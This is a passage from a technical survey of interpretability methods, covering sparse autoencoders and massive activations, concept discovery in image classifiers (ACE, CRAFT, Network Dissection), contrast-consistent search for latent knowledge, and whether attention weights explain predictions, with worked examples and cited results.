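Some of the disagreement comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models produce in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and which have a role in attention sinks. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, massive activations put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

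When the first principal component (PC1) holds most of the variance, it inflates an SAE's explained variance. Suppose PC1 holds 97 percent of the variance, as in GPT-2, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. If the SAE misses 14 percent of the remaining variance, it misses only 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042 of the total, so it explains 99.6 percent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

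It also distorts the ranking of latents by importance, which researchers often measure by how much worse the model predicts text after they remove each latent. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random.

For example, suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation (10, 0). It could use one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10, or two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would also work, and a different random start can lead to a different pair. If a researcher removes one latent from the pair, the second coordinates no longer cancel, and the resulting error of 3.75 in that coordinate makes the removed latent look important.

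TopK does not favor the single latent over the pair if both solutions fit its limit, but an L1 penalty does, because the pair's total is 12.5 and the single latent's is 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The L1 penalty thus has an advantage here over the methods that replaced it to avoid shrinkage.

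The proposed correction subtracts the PC1 component from every activation, trains the SAE on the remainder with the same objective, and adds the component back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by up to 33.9 percent and the damage the SAE's output did to the model's predictions by up to 44 percent. For an existing SAE, a researcher can instead leave latents that are partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4 percent of the active dictionary, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 latents recur.

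The correction makes the top-ranked latents more trustworthy, but across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recur stays between 44 and 68 percent. The two Gemma 2 models had little room to improve, since 87 and 92 percent of their top latents already recurred. The correction also helped unevenly with controlling a model. Delisle and Tan used five top latents to switch a model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Success rose from 0 to 37.5 percent on Pythia 1.4B, but only to 2 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B.

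This affects some published SAEs more than others. In Gemma Scope 2, the typical error outside PC1 is about twice the overall figure. In Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the overall figure on unfiltered text, but nearly equal to it once the most extreme activations are removed. Alibaba removed such activations before training.

### Supervised baselines and unknown concepts

Random controls set a minimum standard for SAEs, and simple methods that use labels, such as linear probes, set a higher one. Chanin summarises several comparisons with such methods, in which SAEs did worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression on activations beat probes built on SAE latents, even with few labels, with wrong labels, or when the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting or steering with the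 difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Google DeepMind's team got similar results on a safety-related probing task.

The probing result is not very surprising. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they may lose some. The latents could still have helped when labels were scarce, if the SAE had already isolated the right concept, but they did not.

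Supervised methods, however, need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so the best reason to use one is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Many of the failures above matter less for this purpose. Researchers can use a latent to form a hypothesis and then test it with labelled examples or interventions, so a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. If two training runs produce different latents, researchers can examine both.

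There is less evidence that SAEs help with such open-ended work. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested whether they help language models predict a target model's behaviour. Each predictor saw a transcript, and some could also make five queries about the target model's activations, using an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than the transcript alone did, for either of two target models or any of three families of predictor. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, where investigators look for a trait deliberately trained into a model. Such a trait may be easier to find than whatever explains a model's ordinary behaviour.

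The synthetic results are more worrying than the poor benchmark scores for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. The SAEs found common features but missed most of the rare ones, and a concept that nobody has thought to look for may well be rare. Failure to find a latent for such a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

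## Other ways to find concepts without labels

Researchers were looking for concepts in the activations of image classifiers before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular, and some of the older methods are still in use. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods, along with SAEs, as ways to approximate a table of activations A, with one row per piece of input, by a product ZDᵀ. D holds the concept directions, and Z holds the strength of each concept in each row. The methods differ in what they allow Z and D to contain. In clustering, each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative factorisation allows any non-negative numbers in both Z and D. An SAE limits how many strengths can be non-zero and computes them with an encoder.

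### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class of an image classifier at a time and needs about 50 images of that class.

1. Cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the gaps with grey, and record the classifier's activation.
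3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images.
4. Score each cluster by the share of the class's images on which a small step in the cluster's direction raises the score for the class.

The output is a ranked list of clusters, each shown as a few segments. For police vans, the top clusters included tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

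People given five segments from one cluster and one from elsewhere found the odd one out 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what the segments in a cluster had in common. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56 percent on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE can split one concept into several, as when it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea separately. It also has to put each segment in one cluster, even if the segment shows two things. The grey filling produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on, which may distort the activations.

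### Factorising activations

CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoids the last two problems. It uses rectangular crops, which need no filling, and lets each crop contain several concepts. The crops come from images that the network assigns to the class, whether rightly or wrongly. ReLU makes their activations non-negative, so CRAFT can look for two non-negative matrices U and W that minimise

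½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strength of each concept in one crop. Since no entry in either matrix is negative, concepts can only add to an activation and never cancel each other.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and the class "chain saw" has two concepts: the engine, with direction (2, 1, 0), and the blade, with direction (0, 1, 2).

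| Crop | Activation | Engine strength | Blade strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Blade alone, close up | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The factorisation is not unique in general, but it recovers both concepts here, up to scale, because some crops show only one of them. If the only crops had strengths (2, 1) and (1, 2), their activations would be (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). Those two activations would fit the data equally well as concept directions, and each "concept" would be a mixture of engine and blade.

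To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies every strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network on it. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

S_i = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except m_i) ] / Var(Y)

where Y is the score for the class and m_i is the multiplier for concept i. This is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when the other multipliers stay fixed. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = m₁m₂, so that the score needs both concepts, each index is about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

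If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts. It takes the 10 percent of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer details. When people had to choose whether the original concept or one of its sub-concepts fitted a crop better, they chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's output on new images. They divided the accuracy of participants who saw explanations by the accuracy of those who saw none. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the ratio was 1.53 with CRAFT and 1.15 with ACE. For a classifier of red foxes and kit foxes, it was 0.87 with CRAFT and 0.78 with ACE, so people predicted more accurately without explanations.

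CRAFT's concepts can also leave out information that the prediction depends on. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "Train", only 40 percent of the images were still classified correctly. CRAFT minimizes squared error, which treats every direction in activation space alike, but the classifier's last layer may be very sensitive to a direction in which the activations vary little.

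FACE therefore adds a second term to the loss:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) )

Here h stands for the rest of the network, so the KL term penalises reconstructions that change its class probabilities. With this term, all the images kept their labels. On ImageNet, removing FACE's top-ranked concepts also harmed accuracy more than removing CRAFT's, with deletion scores of 0.89 and 0.75. Some of that gain is expected, because FACE optimises agreement with the classifier and the score measures the classifier's accuracy. Preserving the prediction also doesn't make the factorisation unique. FACE works only on convolutional networks, and Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people find its concepts easier to understand.

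### Unstable concepts and archetypal dictionaries

SAEs reconstruct activations better than the older methods, but their concepts change more from one training run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. To measure this change, they paired the directions from different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

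| Method | Variance explained | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF (directions may have negative entries) | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Every dictionary direction in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dictionary could contain (0.5, 0.5) but not (−1, −1), which points away from both. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduced them to 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version lets each direction move slightly outside the range of these averages, so it reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

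They also made collages of four objects each and checked whether every object got its own latent. The relaxed version identified objects with 94 to 96 percent accuracy, compared with 81 to 83 percent for TopK. However, the researchers set the number of latents to the number of different objects, and nobody knows that second number for a real model.

The stability figure also needs some caution. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, so runs that share their centres also share a starting point, which may explain part of their agreement. The relaxed dictionary has a coherence of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, so at least two of its directions are nearly the same, and its stability can't come from the uniqueness guarantees that require low coherence. An archetypal dictionary is a good choice for someone who needs to find the same concepts in repeated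 runs, but those concepts aren't necessarily ones that the network uses.

### Naming units by overlap

The concepts that these methods find have no names. Researchers usually name a concept by looking at the images that activate it most, as Fel and colleagues did for a DINOv2 latent that is active on barbers but not on their customers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that automates this step for the units of a convolutional network. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures.

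For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. It then compares this region with the labelled region for each concept, over all the images:

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

If a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 20,000, and the two overlap on 3,000, the IoU is 3,000/27,000, or about 0.11. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8 percent of their area.

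The method passed a control in which Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer in a network trained to recognise places. A rotation keeps all the information, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. In this network, individual units were therefore much easier to name than arbitrary directions, although Szegedy and colleagues had found no such difference.

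The units can be found without labels, but naming them requires labelled data. A unit that detects something not marked in Broden gets a low score or a wrong name. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a later method that allows combinations such as "cat OR dog" for polysemantic units, but the parts still come from the labelled data. CLIP-Dissect replaces the marked regions with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, the method works on unlabelled images but still needs a list of candidate words.

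Newer methods use generative models to write the names. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label neurons iteratively, including those of DINOv3. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also gives a vision-language model contrasting examples, and labels both SAE latents and ordinary units. Nobody has to mark regions for these methods, but the labelling models learned their words from human text and captions, so concepts that people have no word for are still hard to name.

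### Searching for a consistent direction

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for the concept of truth without using true or false labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the knowledge in a language model even when its output is false. They reasoned that the probabilities that a statement and its negation are true should add up to one, and that few other features share this property.

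The input is a set of yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of each question (x⁺) and "No" to another (x⁻), and records the model's activation for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the answer word alone no longer separates them. It then trains a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

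[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas if both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85.

The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires a little labelled data. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with questions that had wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed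 above 82 percent.

### Arbitrary features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Let h(q) be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. In the second term, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so their minimum is also 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer is h(q).

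A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to follow any yes-no pattern exactly by replacing p with 1 − p for both versions of each question on which its answer differs from the pattern. The new probe has the same loss, provided that the second term of the loss treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, as in a corrected version of the loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. With fewer activations than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any pattern on its training data, but an arbitrary pattern would not carry over to new questions. What CCS finds in practice therefore depends on which features stand out in the activations. Similarly, VAEs separate factors only with the help of biases that are not part of the loss.

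Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then classified the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance, and from many random starts it predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word Alice used, rather than the model's representation of what she believes.

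A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar effect. Principal component analysis, which does not use consistency, agreed with CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Much of CCS's success may therefore come from the pairs of prompts rather than the loss.

Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict internet text.

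### Consistency search since the refutation

Later work has tried to control which feature the search finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which removes distracting features such as "Banana" if they form separate clusters. This improved accuracy in several settings, but the proof still applies to the features that remain.

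Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the second term of the loss does more than prevent answers of 0.5. It also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. They argue that this matters because consistency means little where there is hardly any variation. Readings of 0.1 and −0.1 for a statement and its negation cancel exactly, but so would almost any readings that small. Their alternative looks for the direction of length 1 that minimises the sum of

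(reading for x⁺) × (reading for x⁻)

over all pairs. Readings of 3 and −3 contribute −9, and readings of 0.1 and −0.1 only −0.01. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. With CCS it can matter a great deal: on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on Llama 2 7B ranged from 49 to 90 percent over 30 starts.

The solution also ranks the other directions by the same measure, which can reveal when the pairs differ in more than truth. On COPA, which contains questions about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. But Schouten and Bloem needed labels to learn that the second direction was the one that tracked correct answers.

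The CCS loss is still in use, for instance in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). If a few labels are available, a simpler option is to compute a direction from the average difference between activations, as *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) does with fifty labelled examples and no training. This does not help with questions whose answers people don't know, which were the main reason for doing without labels.

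## Reading attention weights as explanations

Unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder, attention weights seem readable without labels. Each weight belongs to a pair of tokens, so it is easy to draw as a line between two words or as shading over a sentence. The weights sum to one, so they look like shares of importance, and they are also part of the model's computation.

Some of the patterns also make sense to people. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes attention heads that Clark and colleagues found in 2019. One kind links a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", and another links a pronoun to the person it stands for, such as "her" to "lawyer".

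Very different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. A heatmap would highlight only the middle word for the first set of weights and only the outer two for the second.

Value vectors in real models have more entries, but the problem remains for long texts. If the vectors have 64 entries, the weights must satisfy 64 equations and also sum to one. So when a head attends to more than 65 tokens, some other set of weights always gives exactly the same output.

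Heatmaps also show the weight on a position as if it were a weight on the word there, although after the first layer that position's vector contains information from other words too.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights in bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks were classifying texts (including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries), answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

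If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two such measures. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out score, the change in the output after deleting the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs.

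The average τ between the LSTM's attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For attention and leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When a simple layer that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, the range for gradients rose to 0.48 to 0.84. Neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, but this is probably not the main reason for the low correlations, because gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with the LSTM's attention.

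If attention weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

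They then searched for the most different weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), where m = (α + β)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no position has nonzero weight in both sets, as with (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) in the earlier example. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original was close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01.

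In one exception, when the model found that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the discharge summary revealed the diagnosis. For many other texts, the final layer would have produced the same answer whatever the attention weights were. The experiment does not show whether a trained network would ever produce the alternative weights by itself.

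### A whole model as the adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for other attention weights that give nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. An average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 tokens, and the output depends on a single number, so it would be surprising if no other weights worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that a second one does not make the first false.

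They proposed a stricter adversary, a complete second model that has to work on every text. They trained it to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights, by minimising

loss = TVD(predictions) − λ KL(adversary's weights ‖ original weights)

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention weights apart.

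Such adversaries do exist. On IMDb, one adversary's weights diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.615, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the earlier search had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change, but their results on most datasets still supported the claim that the weights change easily.

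They also tested whether the models needed attention. When every word had equal weight, F1 on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights can hardly affect the results there, so we can learn little from such a dataset about attention in models that depend on it.

Their last test used a separate diagnostic network, which processes each word on its own and averages the results using weights the researchers supply. If the LSTM's attention weights mark the words that matter for the task, they should help this simpler network too. The table gives the diagnostic network's F1 scores.

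| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network did better with the LSTM's weights than with those it learned for itself, and on both sets of film reviews it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The adversary's weights scored well on the anemia data, perhaps because they stayed closer to the original weights there. So the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task.

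This is a weaker claim than the one Jain and Wallace denied. A word can be useful to the diagnostic network even if the LSTM based its answer on something else. The IMDb adversary, for example, classified reviews as well as the original model did while attending to words that were of little use to a simpler network. Its heatmap would have misled anyone who read it as a list of the evidence.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

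Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why the weights matter so little in these LSTMs. Because the final layer is linear, the model's score before the last nonlinearity is

score = Σ αᵢ (w·hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the hidden state of word i. Each term in brackets is the score the model would give if all the attention were on that word. If these scores are all the same, every possible set of weights gives the same prediction.

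The LSTMs came fairly close to this. On news articles, a hidden state by itself gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887, because the LSTM had spread the evidence over nearly every position. When Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its own word's input vector, the average fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9. The penalty itself reduced F1 by only about one point.

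None of these experiments used a transformer, so their numbers do not apply directly to transformers, but transformers also mix information between positions. This mixing may be worse in deep networks. In preliminary runs on IMDb, the loss from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one LSTM layer to 1.4 with three. A transformer's residual connections keep each word's own vector in the residual stream, but that may not help much, since adding the word's vector to the LSTM's hidden states made little difference on most datasets.

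How well attention weights work as explanations also depends on the type of attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information hidden states contain about the output. In an LSTM with additive attention, an older design, states with higher weights tended to contain more. Weights from the scaled dot-product attention used in transformers were a poorer guide. The information in a hidden state may also have come from words other than the one at that position.

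On the other hand, changing the attention weights in an early transformer layer also changes the queries and keys of every later layer, so it may be harder to swap one set of weights for another without side effects. The LSTM experiments are a good reason not to trust a transformer's heatmap without further evidence, but we can't tell from them how often it is wrong.

### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the original tokens. It averages the heads of each layer k into one matrix A_k, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, halves the sum so that each row still sums to one, and multiplies the layers together:

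R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

Each row of R describes one final position in terms of the original tokens. For example, take a text of two tokens in a model that reads from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself. The second has weights (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. After averaging with the identity, its rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). Its row in R is

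0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.46, 0.54)

The last layer alone suggests that the first token contributes 20 percent, but rollout attributes 46 percent to it, because the second position already included much of the first token's information after layer 1 and then attended mostly to itself.

Attention flow, from the same paper, treats these halved weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and computes the largest possible flow from each token to the final position. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, whereas the flow through a path is limited by its narrowest pipe. In the example, the maximum flow from the first token is 0.5, with 0.1 passing through its own position and 0.4 through the second. The maximum flow from the second token is 0.6. The flows need not sum to one because each is computed separately, using the full capacity of the pipes.

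Both methods assume all heads matter equally and the residual connection always carries half of the information. They leave out the MLPs and the content of the value vectors. They also produce the same map for every class, so they cannot show why an image classifier predicted "cat" rather than "dog".

### Adding values, gradients and relevance

An attention head can give a token a large weight but copy almost nothing from it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has been applied. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. The products are 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token contributes more. This correction matters especially for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights regardless of content.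 However, a long vector may still point in a direction that has little effect on later layers.

Gradients can take the later layers into account. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a class score y with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

G = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A), multiplied entry by entry

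Gradient attention rollout combines such gradient-weighted maps across layers. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2 and 3, suppose y is the output itself. The gradient for each weight is then the value at that position, so the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give products of 0.5, 0 and 1.5. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 0, 2 and 0. The method measures what the actual weights contributed, but different weights can still produce the same output. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes.

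Relevance propagation starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, keeping the total constant. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe AttnLRP, a version for transformers. A head's output is the product of its attention weights A and values V, and AttnLRP divides the output's relevance between them so that

Σ R_A + Σ R_V = Σ R_output

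AttnLRP splits each position's contribution equally between its attention weight and its value. In the example, the output of 2 consists of 0.5 from the first position and 1.5 from the third. The first position's weight and value therefore receive 0.25 each, and the third's receive 0.75 each, for a total of 2. AttnLRP then passes the weights' share back to the queries and keys through a linear approximation of the softmax. As a result, a token can get credit for attracting attention as well as for the content it supplied.

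The conservation rule keeps the total relevance unchanged at this step, but it doesn't ensure that the right tokens receive it. Giving the full 2 to the first position would also satisfy the rule.

### Removing heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested whether the heads with the largest attention weights matter most by setting the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time. According to Kadem and Zheng, most heads contributed little to performance, and those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Removing some prominent heads had almost no effect. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often changed little, and that removing other words sometimes changed a great deal.

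As with other ablations, a small effect from removing a head does not prove that the head does nothing. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may leave performance unchanged, even though removing both would severely reduce it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The usual tests for images remove or restore parts of the input. A deletion test removes the patches of an image in order of their score on the map, highest first, and records the model's probability for its predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of patches removed, and a smaller area is better. If an image has four patches and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.25. With a worse ranking, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.725. An insertion test starts with an empty image and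 restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

The difficulty is that a patch has to be replaced with something. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of map for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They tried several replacements and attention masking, which excludes a patch from the attention computation. Grad-CAM, one of the seven, weights a late layer's activations by their gradients. The table shows some of the deletion areas, where lower is better.

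| Map | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every map scored about the same as a random ranking. The "black" value was far below anything in the scans, so a few such patches probably disrupt the prediction wherever they are placed. Someone who used only this test might conclude that none of the maps was useful.

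The choice of class also matters. Gradient-based maps are specific to one class, unlike plain rollout and last-layer attention. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient maps over all classes, the deletion area for gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as for plain rollout (0.413) and last-layer attention (0.407). Much of the benefit of gradients may therefore come from targeting a particular class. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57 percent of them, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

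Changing what replaces the deleted pixels can also reverse a result. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used maps of defects on semiconductor wafers. Rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM on three other networks. These runs set deleted pixels to zero, the background value. In a check with one trained copy of each network, blurring the pixels instead raised rollout's area from 0.221 to 0.693, moving rollout from first place to third of four. Blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise.

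The study compares combinations of network and method, so it does not show that rollout is better than Grad-CAM on the same network. It also includes RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and uses only the network's outputs. On the wafers, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks, better than any of the methods that use the network's internals.

On photographs of industrial products, Jia and colleagues found that rollout had the worst deletion area of the four pairs (0.770), but its map overlapped most with the defects people had marked. An engineer would probably have preferred that map, even though it was the worst at identifying what changed the network's prediction.

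### Other pitfalls in comparing image maps

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, seven of them transformers, using 1,000 photographs. Rollout and AttnLRP could be used on only one of the transformers, ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token that attends to the whole image, which the other six lack, and AttnLRP's software has no rules for their kinds of attention. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object in 64 percent of images for rollout, 83 percent for AttnLRP and 93 percent for Grad-CAM, compared with about 61 percent for a random point.

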